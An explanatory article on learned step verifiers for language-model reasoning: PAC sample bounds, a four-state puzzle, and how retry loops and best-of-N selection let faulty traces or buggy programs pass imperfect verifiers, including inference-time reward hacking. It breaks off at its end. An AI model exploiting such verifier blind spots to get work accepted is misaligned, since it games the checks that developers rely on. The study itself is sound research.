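# Why reasoners that backtrack and retry can exploit a verifier trained on a fixed distribution of reasoning traces

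## Reasoning traces, verifiers and the retry loop

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they give an answer. This written work is called a chain of thought, and each step in it should follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Some steps don't follow, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single logical error can derail a much longer solution. Developers therefore train a separate model, called a verifier, to check the steps. Existing proof-checking software needs proofs in a formal language, but language models mostly write plain prose, so the verifier has to learn from examples, typically pieces of reasoning in which somebody has marked the mistakes.

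A verifier trained on example reasoning traces will sometimes be wrong, and its error rate depends on what it has to check. Suppose it does well on traces like its training examples, and a developer then puts it in a loop where the reasoner replaces every rejected step and resubmits until the whole trace passes. The final trace may look quite unlike the training examples, and the verifier will have run many checks instead of one to produce it.

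### What a verifier checks

The definitions that the theory uses come from Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model that proposes the steps is the reasoner (papers also call it the generator or the prover). A reasoning step is a short stretch of text. A reasoning trace is a problem statement x followed by a finite sequence of steps τ₁, τ₂, …, τₗ, and a prefix is the beginning of a trace up to some step. A verifier is a function h that takes the problem and a prefix and outputs YES or NO:

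h(x, (τ₁, …, τₖ)) = YES if τₖ is a valid inference from x and τ₁, …, τₖ₋₁, and NO if it is not.

One call to the verifier therefore checks only the last step in the prefix. To check a whole trace, we run h on each prefix in turn, first τ₁, then τ₁ and τ₂, and so on. The verifier accepts the trace if every run gives YES. Otherwise, it rejects the trace and flags the step that gave the first NO as the first faulty one.

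*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 paper, uses the problem of finding y ≥ 1 such that √(y − 1) = 4. A correct trace squares both sides to get y − 1 = 16 and concludes that y = 17. If the reasoner doubles the 4 by mistake, it writes y − 1 = 8 and concludes that y = 9. A correct verifier outputs NO on y − 1 = 8. But once a prefix contains a faulty step, the verifier may output anything on longer prefixes and still count as correct, so the definition allows either output on y = 9, which does follow from the line above it.

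This matches how people collect the data. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find only the first major mistake in each solution. Lightman and colleagues also stopped their labels at the first incorrect step, partly to limit the annotators' work. Without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake, so stopping there adds little work.

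The definition assumes that someone can judge a step locally, from the problem and the preceding steps. A valid step doesn't have to make progress, so a trace that restated the equation twenty times would pass. Uesato and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a step also counts as a major mistake if nobody could reach the solution without undoing it. Validity doesn't have to be logical, either. In *Verify to Amplify*, a step can be an action in a travel plan, such as booking a particular flight, and the verifier can check it against safety rules or the traveller's preferences. In each case, an oracle, meaning a source of true labels such as a human expert, determines the right answer.

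### Two kinds of mistake

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it outputs YES on a faulty step, and a false rejection when it outputs NO on a correct one. For a whole trace, Balcan and colleagues define these errors by when the verifier first outputs NO, which is too late or never in a false acceptance and too early in a false rejection. A verifier that outputs YES on the faulty step y − 1 = 8 and then NO on y = 9 has therefore made a false acceptance, even though it rejects the trace.

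The papers call these soundness errors and completeness errors, and a verifier that makes no false acceptances is sound. Logicians instead call a proof system sound if everything provable in it is true, and complete if everything true is provable in it. Balcan and colleagues (2025) warn against confusing the two usages.

False acceptance is usually worse than false rejection. After a false rejection, the reasoner can propose another step with some extra computation, but a falsely accepted step becomes part of the prefix, and the reasoner builds on it. The definition above requires nothing of a verifier once the prefix contains an error, so even a verifier that meets the definition perfectly from then on need not catch the error later. Balcan and colleagues stress this asymmetry with legal and medical uses in mind.

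False rejections cause problems too. A verifier that always outputs NO is sound but useless. A rejection can also change what the reasoner does next, and *Verify to Amplify* constructs a case in which wrongly rejecting a correct step leads the reasoner to a faulty step that the verifier then accepts.

### Process reward models

In practice, the most common learned step verifier is the process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. Uesato and colleagues trained an early process reward model on grade-school word problems, with 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues used harder competition mathematics problems and released 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model's score is typically a number between 0 and 1, so it needs a cut-off to match the YES or NO verdict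 used in the theory.

Human labels are expensive, so later work has looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026), which takes its own labels from the proof checker Lean, describes the common alternative of having a model continue from a given step many times and measuring how often it reaches the right answer. As Balcan and colleagues note, a flawed step can score well this way if the reasoner tends to recover from it. The score then estimates a particular reasoner's chance of success rather than the validity of the step, which is what the verifiers in the theory assess.

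Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the uses people make of these models, and there are three main ones:

- **Choosing among finished solutions.** The reasoner writes N complete solutions and the process reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection. With N = 1,860, Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems this way, against 69.6% by taking the most common answer. Researchers still test new models like this: *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does so with N from 8 to 128.
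- **Guiding a search.** The scores apply to partial solutions, and the search extends the promising ones and drops the rest. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such methods, makes their success depend on the quality of the reward function.
- **Training the reasoner.** The scores decide which reasoning the model learns to produce. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each next step, kept the one with the highest score, continued from there to the end, and then trained the reasoner to imitate the results.

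Verifier scores can affect what the reasoner writes during search and training, but not in best-of-N selection, where the solutions are complete before scoring starts. A verifier can also be used to determine when a model should stop revising its work, which is close to the retry loop. *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions this use alongside selection.

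### The retry loop

In the retry loop the reasoner replaces a rejected step and asks again. *Verify to Amplify* sets out a version that goes one step at a time. With a single reasoner it runs as follows:

1. Start with the problem and an empty prefix.
2. The reasoner proposes a next step.
3. The verifier takes the problem and the prefix, with the proposed step at its end, and outputs YES or NO.
4. On YES, the step joins the prefix for good. If the trace is now complete, the loop returns it as the answer. If not, go back to 2 for the next position.
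5. On NO, the loop discards the step, and the reasoner proposes another for the same position, as in 2.
6. If the tries at one position reach a set limit, the loop stops and returns "I don't know".

This list does not include the oracle, which could check the verifier's verdicts during training. Once in use, the loop relies on those verdicts alone.

The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues describes a looser version in which the reasoner writes a whole trace, learns that step i is faulty, goes back to replace it, and repeats this until a trace passes. The step-by-step version never reopens a step that the verifier has accepted, while other backtracking methods do. After a rejection, some reasoners draw the next attempt from the same distribution as before, while others take into account the whole record of proposals and verdicts on that problem.

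A retry loop can make an unreliable reasoner much more reliable. Without the loop, a reasoner that gets each next step right half the time produces a fully correct twenty-step trace with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, the chance that all ten tries at a position fail is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so the loop completes all twenty steps with probability (1 − 1/1024)²⁰, or about 98%. In the other 2% of cases it returns "I don't know", so it never returns a wrong trace.

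The calculation assumes that tries are independent and that the reasoner always has the same even chance of getting the next step right after a correct prefix. Balcan and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for reasoners that have at least some fixed chance of a correct next step. Real systems, including one that reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, already use learned verifiers. But the calculation requires a perfect verifier, and a verifier that learned from examples isn't perfect.

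### A puzzle with four states

A very small example is enough to show what can go wrong. It is a cut-down relative of the graph puzzles in both papers by Balcan and colleagues, where the positions of a puzzle are points, the moves are arrows between them, and a solution is a path. (The 2026 version is a river-crossing puzzle, with a farmer and a boat that holds only a few items.)

The puzzle has four states: S, A, B and G. The player starts at S and wants to reach G. The legal moves are S to A, A to B, and B to G, so the only correct solution is S-A-B-G. The move from A to G is an illegal shortcut.

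A reasoning step here is a single move from the current state, and a trace is complete when it reaches G. A verifier is any set of permitted moves. It outputs YES if the last move is in its set and NO if it isn't. Each of the four states has moves to the other three, so there are 12 possible moves. Each move is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible verifiers. These form the verifier class, H, from which a learning algorithm has to pick one. The true rules are one of the 4,096 sets, so the puzzle satisfies realizability, the assumption that some verifier in the class is right about every step.

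The true verifier, run on the trace S-A-G, outputs YES on S to A and NO on A to G, so the trace first goes wrong at its second step. A verifier whose set contains A to G as well as the three legal moves would accept this trace, which is a false acceptance. A verifier whose set lacks A to B would reject the correct solution at its second step, which is a false rejection.

The learner is given traces drawn from a fixed distribution, D, but not the rules. Each trace is labeled either "correct" or with the position of its first faulty step. In this puzzle, D contains only two kinds of trace. One is the correct solution, S-A-B-G. The other starts with the move from S to B and is labeled faulty at step one. No training trace contains the move from A to G, and no test trace will either if the test traces are also drawn from D.

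The reasoner in the retry loop is under no such restriction. After one or two rejections, it may well propose going straight from A to G. Learning theory can guarantee that a verifier will rarely err on fresh traces from D. Balcan and colleagues observe that this guarantee does not carry over to the trace that finally passes, because the reasoner has queried the verifier many times and its new attempts may no longer resemble the training data.

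## What training on sampled traces guarantees

Balcan and colleagues call a verifier "simple" if it does well on new traces from the distribution it learned from. Their guarantee for simple verifiers is a result in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard framework for working out how many examples a learner needs.

### The definition

D is a probability distribution over pairs of a problem and a trace of at most T steps, and it produces both correct and faulty traces. The learner receives m independent draws from D, each labeled as in the puzzle. The labels always agree with a true verifier h* in the class H. The learner knows H but not D or h*. The set of possible reasoning steps can be infinite, which suits free-text steps.

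Suppose the learner outputs a verifier h. To score h on a trace, let f be the position of the first faulty step, or the length of the trace if every step is correct. Then h makes an error on the trace if

h(x, (τ₁, …, τⱼ)) ≠ h*(x, (τ₁, …, τⱼ)) for some j ≤ f.

The verifier h has to output YES on every step before the first fault and NO on the fault itself. False acceptances and false rejections count equally. This is stricter than per-step accuracy. A verifier with an independent 1% chance of error on each step makes an error on about 18% of correct twenty-step traces.

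The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ, both between 0 and 1. A learner meets it with m traces if, for every h* in H and every distribution D, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its output h satisfies

Pr[h makes an error on a fresh trace from D] ≤ ε.

The δ allows for an unrepresentative training sample, such as m near-copies of one easy solution, from which no learner could be expected to do well. The ε allows for traces too rare to show up even in a typical sample. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of training samples lead to a verifier that errs on at most 1% of fresh traces from D.

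### The proof for a finite class

When H is finite, the learner can be very simple: it outputs any verifier in H that makes no error on the training traces. Balcan and colleagues prove that this works with

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

traces, rounded up. Call a verifier "bad" if its error rate on D is above ε. The proof bounds the chance that a bad verifier gets through training without an error.

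1. On one random trace from D, a given bad verifier avoids error with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The m traces are independent, so it avoids error on all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad verifiers. The chance that at least one gets through is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H|e^(−εm). (This step is called a union bound.)
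4. Requiring |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives εm ≥ ln|H| + ln(1/δ), which is the formula above.
5. The true verifier h* is in H and never errs, so at least one verifier always gets through. With probability at least 1 − δ no bad verifier does, and then any verifier the learner picks has an error rate of at most ε.

The puzzle from the previous section has |H| = 4,096, so ln|H| is about 8.32. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00, and the formula gives 100 × 11.31, or 1,132 traces after rounding up. With that many traces, a given bad verifier has less than about a 1 in 87,000 chance of classifying them all correctly. The chance that any bad verifier among the 4,096 candidates does so is therefore less than 5%.

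The number of traces needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so a much larger class requires relatively few more. One of Balcan and colleagues' examples is a class of K language models, each of which could serve as the verifier. At the same ε and δ, choosing among 1,000 models takes 991 traces, and choosing among a million takes 1,682. Greater confidence also requires relatively few more traces. In the puzzle, cutting δ from 5% to one in a million raises the requirement only to 2,214. Greater accuracy requires many more, since an ε of 0.001 takes 11,314 traces even with δ at 5%.

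Still, some classes are too large for the formula to be useful in practice. A puzzle with 100 states has 9,900 possible moves and therefore 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ verifiers, for which the formula requires about 687,000 traces. If H is every setting of a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, it requires about 1.1 trillion. Both numbers exceed the 75,000 labeled solutions that Lightman and colleagues had.

Developers can get around this by testing the finished verifier on traces they kept out of training. The proof above covers that test with |H| = 1, because there is now only one verifier to consider. If its error rate is above 1%, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 fresh traces from D without an error. So a good score on held-out traces gives the same kind of guarantee as the theorem, again about traces from D.

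### Infinite classes and long traces

The formula doesn't work if H is infinite, as it is when verifiers have a setting that can be any real number. The usual replacement for ln|H| is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs (each a problem together with a prefix) on which the verifiers in H can produce every possible pattern of YES and NO. In the puzzle, a verifier can permit or forbid each of the 12 moves independently, so the VC dimension is 12.

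An infinite class can have a very small VC dimension. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the problem is a number, each step subtracts another number from it, and a step is valid if the result lies in an unknown interval. There are infinitely many possible intervals. For any two different results, an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. But no interval can contain the smallest and largest of three different results without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

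For a class with VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues give a bound of

O((1/ε)(d log T + log(1/δ)))

traces, where the O hides a constant factor. The maximum trace length T did not appear at all in the finite case, and here it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 20 steps to 2,000 multiplies log T by about 2.5.

To see why, note that m traces contain at most mT prefixes. Two verifiers that give the same answers on all of those prefixes make errors on exactly the same traces, so the proof can count patterns of answers instead of verifiers. A result called Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to (emT/d)ᵈ once mT is at least d. That number takes the place of |H| in the union bound, and its logarithm is d ln(emT/d). (The full proof needs some extra care, because the patterns depend on which traces are in the sample.)

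The argument comes from *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025), which studies learning to generate traces instead of checking them. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues stress that the argument relies on using the same rule at every step. With a separate rule for each position, a learner would have to learn T rules, and the number of traces needed would grow in proportion to T. Their bound for a learner that outputs any rule consistent with the data has an additional factor of log(1/ε), which Balcan and colleagues leave out.

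Whether the log T is necessary depends on the learner. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proves that an optimal learner needs at most a constant factor more examples to get a whole list of labels right than to get one label right. But a learner that picks at random among the consistent rules can do worse, and Li's example of this carries over directly to verifiers.

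In the simplest version, every possible step is a string of q bits. The true verifier permits every step, and each of the others forbids exactly one. D mostly produces a trivial trace but occasionally produces one of q rare traces. Rare trace r contains every step whose r-th bit is 1. Until the learner has seen a particular rare trace, a random consistent verifier has at least a one-in-three chance of forbidding something in it. The learner therefore has to see most of the q rare traces. Each contains 2^(q−1) steps, so q grows logarithmically with trace length.

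Li's optimal learner is far too slow to run. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes the log T with a much more practical method, at least for generating traces. The method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote at each step. Neither paper explicitly addresses verifiers, and a verifier's answers count only up to the first faulty step, so the positive results would need some adapting.

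### When no verifier in the class is perfect

Step 5 of the proof uses realizability, the assumption that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect, and the main results in *Verify to Amplify* rely on it too. A handful of language models is unlikely to include a perfect verifier, so Balcan and colleagues (2025) also analyze the case where none is perfect.

The learner now outputs the verifier in H with the fewest errors on the training traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, that verifier's error rate on D is within ε of the lowest in H. If the best verifier errs on 10% of traces and ε is 0.01, the learner's verifier is only guaranteed to err on at most 11%.

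Without a perfect verifier, the number of traces needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the realizable case, a single error is enough to rule a verifier out. Here the learner has to compare error rates measured on a sample of m traces, and the noise in those measurements shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many traces. With the constants from Balcan and colleagues' proof, a class of 4,096 verifiers needs about 240,000 traces, compared with 1,132 in the realizable case at the same ε and δ.

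### What the error rate averages over

In all of these results, ε limits the average error over D, and the errors don't have to be spread evenly. Suppose D draws from 10,000 equally common problems. A verifier could be wrong on every trace for 100 of them, right on everything else, and still have an error rate of 1%. The guarantee therefore gives no error rate for any single problem.

The guarantee limits how often D produces a faulty trace that the verifier accepts. It doesn't give the share of accepted traces that are faulty, because that also depends on how often the reasoner is right.

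The theorem guarantees nothing about a trace that D never produces. In the puzzle, a learner that has seen both kinds of trace in D knows that S to A, A to B and B to G are legal and that S to B is not. The data don't determine whether the other 8 of the 12 moves are legal, so 2⁸ = 256 verifiers fit the data perfectly. All 256 have an error rate of zero on D, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

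Of the 256 verifiers, 128 permit the shortcut from A to G and therefore accept S-A-G. A verifier that permits the illegal move from B to A accepts S-A-B-A-B-G. Of the 8 unsettled moves, 3 lead out of G, where a trace has already ended, so permitting them does no harm. Each of the other 5 lets through some faulty trace, so a sound verifier has to forbid all 5, and only 2³ = 8 of the 256 do. The learner in the theorem may output any of the 256.

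More training data from D would not help, since it would only repeat the same two traces. A cautious learner that permitted only the moves it had seen in correct traces would learn exactly the true rules of this puzzle. But in a second puzzle where A to G is legal and everything else is the same, D would produce the same two traces with the same labels. The cautious learner would then output the same verifier, which would reject a correct solution. No learner can use traces from D to tell the two puzzles apart, so whatever verdict its verifier gives on A to G will be wrong in one of them.

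## Retrying until something passes

In the simplest retry loop, the reasoner gets no feedback from a rejection. It discards the trace and writes another from scratch, so each try is an independent draw from the same distribution. If that distribution is D, there is no distribution shift, and the verifier's error rate on each try is the same as in testing. But the loop keeps only the first trace that gets a YES, and the probability that this trace is wrong can be much higher than the verifier's error rate.

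### How often an accepted trace is wrong

Take a single problem. Let p be the chance that a try is correct, f the chance that the verifier accepts a faulty try, and t the chance that it accepts a correct one. A try is faulty and passes with probability (1 − p)f. It is correct and passes with probability pt. By Bayes' theorem, the share of accepted traces that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt).

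Suppose p = 0.01, f = 0.02 and t = 0.95. In 10,000 tries there are on average 100 correct traces, of which the verifier accepts 95, and 9,900 faulty ones, of which it accepts 198. The verifier is right about 98% of the tries. Yet 198 of the 293 accepted traces, about 68%, are wrong. (Screening tests for rare diseases have the same problem: most positive results can be false even when the test is quite accurate.)

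With the same verifier, the wrong share is about 2% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0.1 and 95% at p = 0.001. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula for t = 1 and proves that the wrong share always rises as p falls. Keeping the wrong share to 5% at p = 0.01 would require an f of about 0.0005, or one false acceptance in 2,000 faulty tries.

If the reasoner cannot solve the problem at all, then p = 0 and every accepted trace is wrong, so the only good outcome is that the verifier rejects every try. With f = 0.02, the chance that it rejects all 100 independent tries is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the loop ends in a false acceptance about 87% of the time.

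Retrying one step at a time keeps p higher, because a single step is easier to get right than a whole trace, but the errors add up over the trace. Suppose the reasoner gets each next step right half the time, the verifier has the same f and t, and there is no limit on tries. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.475/0.485, or about 97.9%, so an accepted 50-step trace has about a 35% chance of being fully correct. For the twenty-step traces in the first section, the chance is about 66%, whereas with a perfect verifier the loop never returned a wrong trace. For 50-step traces to be fully correct 95% of the time, f would have to be about 0.001.

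### What more tries add

Retrying can still be worthwhile. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often it succeeds. If s = (1 − p)f + pt is the chance that a try passes, then a loop with a limit of N tries returns a correct trace with probability

(pt/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted traces that are correct, and N has no effect on it. For p = 0.01, f = 0.02 and t = 0.95, the outcomes are:

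| Limit on tries | Correct trace | Faulty trace | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 17.4% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 30.8% | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| None | 32.4% | 67.6% | 0% |

With 100 tries, a reasoner that is right 1% of the time returns a correct trace 31% of the time. The ceiling of 32.4% is above p, as it is for any verifier that accepts correct traces more often than faulty ones. If a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer, extra tries never hurt. But the same 100 tries also raise the chance of a wrong answer from 2% to 64%, so the loop is a bad choice if wrong answers are harmful.

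Iyengar also proves that the loop's success rate is at most Nf below that of a loop with no false acceptances. With 10 tries, the success rate in the example is 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for a verifier that accepts no faulty traces. So a developer can mostly ignore false acceptances while Nf is small, and the ceiling matters only for longer runs.

A similar calculation applies to the guarantee from the previous section. Each try is a draw from D, so the verifier errs on it with probability at most ε. The chance of any error in N tries is at most Nε, even if the errors are not independent. To keep this bound at 5% for 100 tries, ε has to be 0.0005. For the four-state puzzle, that takes about 22,600 training traces, compared with 1,132 for an ε of 0.01. More training traces can therefore make up for repeated tries, as long as the tries come from D.

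In the puzzle, a verifier that permits the illegal move from A to G can still have an error rate of zero on D, because traces drawn from D never include that move. A reasoner that only draws from D therefore has no chance of exploiting the error, even in 100 attempts. The error becomes dangerous only when feedback changes what the reasoner proposes.

### When the same mistakes keep passing

Apart from the two bounds involving N, the calculations so far assume that tries are independent and that p, f and t don't change between them. This is reasonable when each try at a single problem is sampled afresh. Applying an average f, measured over many problems, to each of those problems is much less reasonable.

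Imagine 1,000 problems that the reasoner cannot solve, where f, the chance that the verifier accepts a faulty trace, averages 0.02. If f is 0.02 on every problem, 100 tries produce a false acceptance on about 867 of them. If the verifier instead accepts every faulty trace on 20 problems and rejects every faulty trace on the other 980, only those 20 end in a false acceptance, all on the first try. With the same average f, errors concentrated on a few problems therefore cause fewer false acceptances over many retries than errors spread across all of them, and a test that draws one trace per problem can't distinguish the two cases.

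Repetition by the reasoner has a similar effect. Suppose it has only five distinct wrong solutions to a problem, and the verifier has an independent 2% chance of accepting each one but always gives the same verdict on the same solution. The chance that a wrong solution passes is then at most about 10%, even after a hundred tries, compared with about 87% if all hundred tries were distinct wrong solutions.

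Asking a verifier again doesn't remove its systematic errors. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models acting as judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of these answers. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors were less uniform, and the nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 percentage points to the success rate with 64 candidates.

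False rejections can also be systematic. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard automatic grader for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. It marks many correct solutions wrong because their answers are worded differently. For a reasoner that never uses the phrase, t is close to zero, and fresh tries won't help.

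### Resampling programs until the tests pass

The best-known statement of the limit on retrying is *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). At the time, there was some hope that a weak model could match a strong one by generating solutions until one passed a check. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on computer programs, with unit tests as the verifier. Unit tests run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones, so a buggy program can pass if none of the inputs triggers the bug. The acceptance formula applies to unit tests in the same way, even though they are not learned verifiers and they judge whole programs instead of steps.

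Stroebl and colleagues tested models on two benchmarks of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether the programs that passed were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger suites.

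This limits how much a weak model can gain from retrying. If only 80% of its passing programs are correct, more tries can't raise its accuracy above 80%, so it will never catch up with a model that is right 85% of the time on its first try. Stroebl and colleagues found that many of the weaker models could not match the single-try accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries.

Iyengar's later measurements on HumanEval are consistent with those of Stroebl and colleagues because the two measure different things. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f in the formula. This rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. This share can be lower for a stronger model because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger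 fraction of them pass. If, for illustration, p is 0.1 for Vicuna-7B and 0.9 for GPT-4o, the formula with t = 1 gives a wrong share of about 12% for Vicuna-7B and 3% for GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked at penalizing wrong programs. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost some number of points, and finding nothing scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they tested from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty, the best number of tries was zero.

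When tasks differ in difficulty, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with the number of tries. The loop finishes easy tasks early, so later tries go mostly to hard ones, where p is low. In a simple model by Stroebl and colleagues, with numbers fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The tests in the model accept every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones.

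The acceptance formula implies that about 4% of passing programs are wrong on the easy tasks and 63% on the hard ones. The chance that a task is easy is 58% before the first try, 17% after one rejection and 3% after two. The third try has a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing a faulty one that passes. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two tries. About 16% of programs that pass on the first try are wrong. With no limit on tries, the wrong share of all passing programs rises to 28%.

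Real models followed this pattern to different degrees. The wrong share rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their results come from human-written tests for short tasks, and weaker tests would probably let more faulty programs through.

Related evidence comes from mathematics, where an automatic grader can mark a solution as correct when a person reading it would not. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic and manual grading for several methods that use more samples. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples under both, but the gap between them never closed, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

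### Where the gain ends

According to these results, retrying works well when f is small compared with p. Among accepted traces, faulty ones outnumber correct ones when (1 − p)f exceeds pt. For small p, this happens when f is roughly equal to p. Many retry loops run on problems where p is very low, because those are the problems a single try doesn't solve.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured how much false acceptances reduce the gain from favouring problems that are likely to be solved. A developer with a fixed number of tries can take turns among the unsolved problems or favour those that a related model has solved before. With a perfect verifier, the second approach solved up to 14 percentage points more of the problems in the hardest sets. Bae then added verifier errors on four hard sets of mathematics and programming problems, where the average p ranged from 0.01 to 0.09.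 An f of 0.02 cut the gain by about 40%, and an f of 0.05 almost removed it.

An accepted problem gets no more tries, whether or not its answer is right. At a false acceptance rate of f = 0.05, 16 tries produce a false acceptance on 56% of the problems the reasoner cannot solve, so few problems are soon left to allocate tries to. False rejections were much less harmful. Even when the verifier rejected 20% of correct answers, the gain stayed about the same or grew.

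False acceptances can even help a badly organised loop. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares a loop that retries each problem until it passes with one that moves on after a failure. With a perfect verifier and a total budget of one try per problem on GSM8K, the first loop solved 33.6% of the problems and the second solved 81.3%. At intermediate budgets, adding false acceptances made the second loop worse but increased the number of problems the first loop solved correctly, because accepting a wrong answer to a problem it could not solve left more tries for the others.

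### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N selection has no fixed cut-off. It picks the solution with the highest score, so a larger N has much the same effect as a stricter cut-off. With N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the reasoner's scores almost half the time. A reward model can rank most pairs of solutions correctly and still give its very highest scores to faulty ones, in which case best-of-N tends to select faulty solutions as N grows.

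Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. Suppose that the scores of correct solutions follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong solutions follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). If correct solutions score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong solution catches up with the best correct one at about

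n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, then n* is about 7 when σ_w is 1.5 and about 3,000 when σ_w is 1.25. These are estimates of where the two maxima cross, so the best N may be somewhat different. A modest change in how much the wrong scores vary can therefore determine whether anyone sees a decline.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct solutions had a higher average score, but wrong ones often had a larger variance, which is necessary for the quality of the selected answer to decline as N grows. More generally, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the scores, the true quality of the selected answer either changes in only one direction or reverses direction exactly once as N grows.

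Experiments have found both plateaus and declines. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) showed that drawing more samples keeps raising the chance that at least one is correct, but that the accuracy of selecting one by reward model or majority vote doesn't rise as much. In Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B on the MATH benchmark, at least one sample was eventually correct for 98% of the problems, while the majority answer was right for about 43%.

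Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small reward model to choose among N answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the hard reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the decline to a large N favouring unusual answers, on which the reward model is unreliable. Lowering the scores of answers unlike the reasoner's typical ones kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% at N = 512, which supports this explanation. Choosing the top-scoring answer can therefore take a verifier outside the cases it handles well, even though every candidate is a fresh sample from the same reasoner.

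But declines like this don't seem to be common. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all involving MBPP+ programs. Only one of the 65 met the paper's statistical test for a rise followed by a fall. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem on MATH-500 and GSM8K, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when it saw both question and answer. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model still had a large lead over majority voting with 1,860 solutions.

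The reward models probably account for most of the difference. Still, Gui and colleagues prove that no pool of candidates can rule out a decline at larger N. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores affects the choice in at most about 3% of cases with 32 candidates, but in over 99% with 5,000.

### Search guided by a verifier

False rejections cause most of the trouble in verifier-guided search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top-scoring partial solutions after each step. They measured each method's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution was correct.

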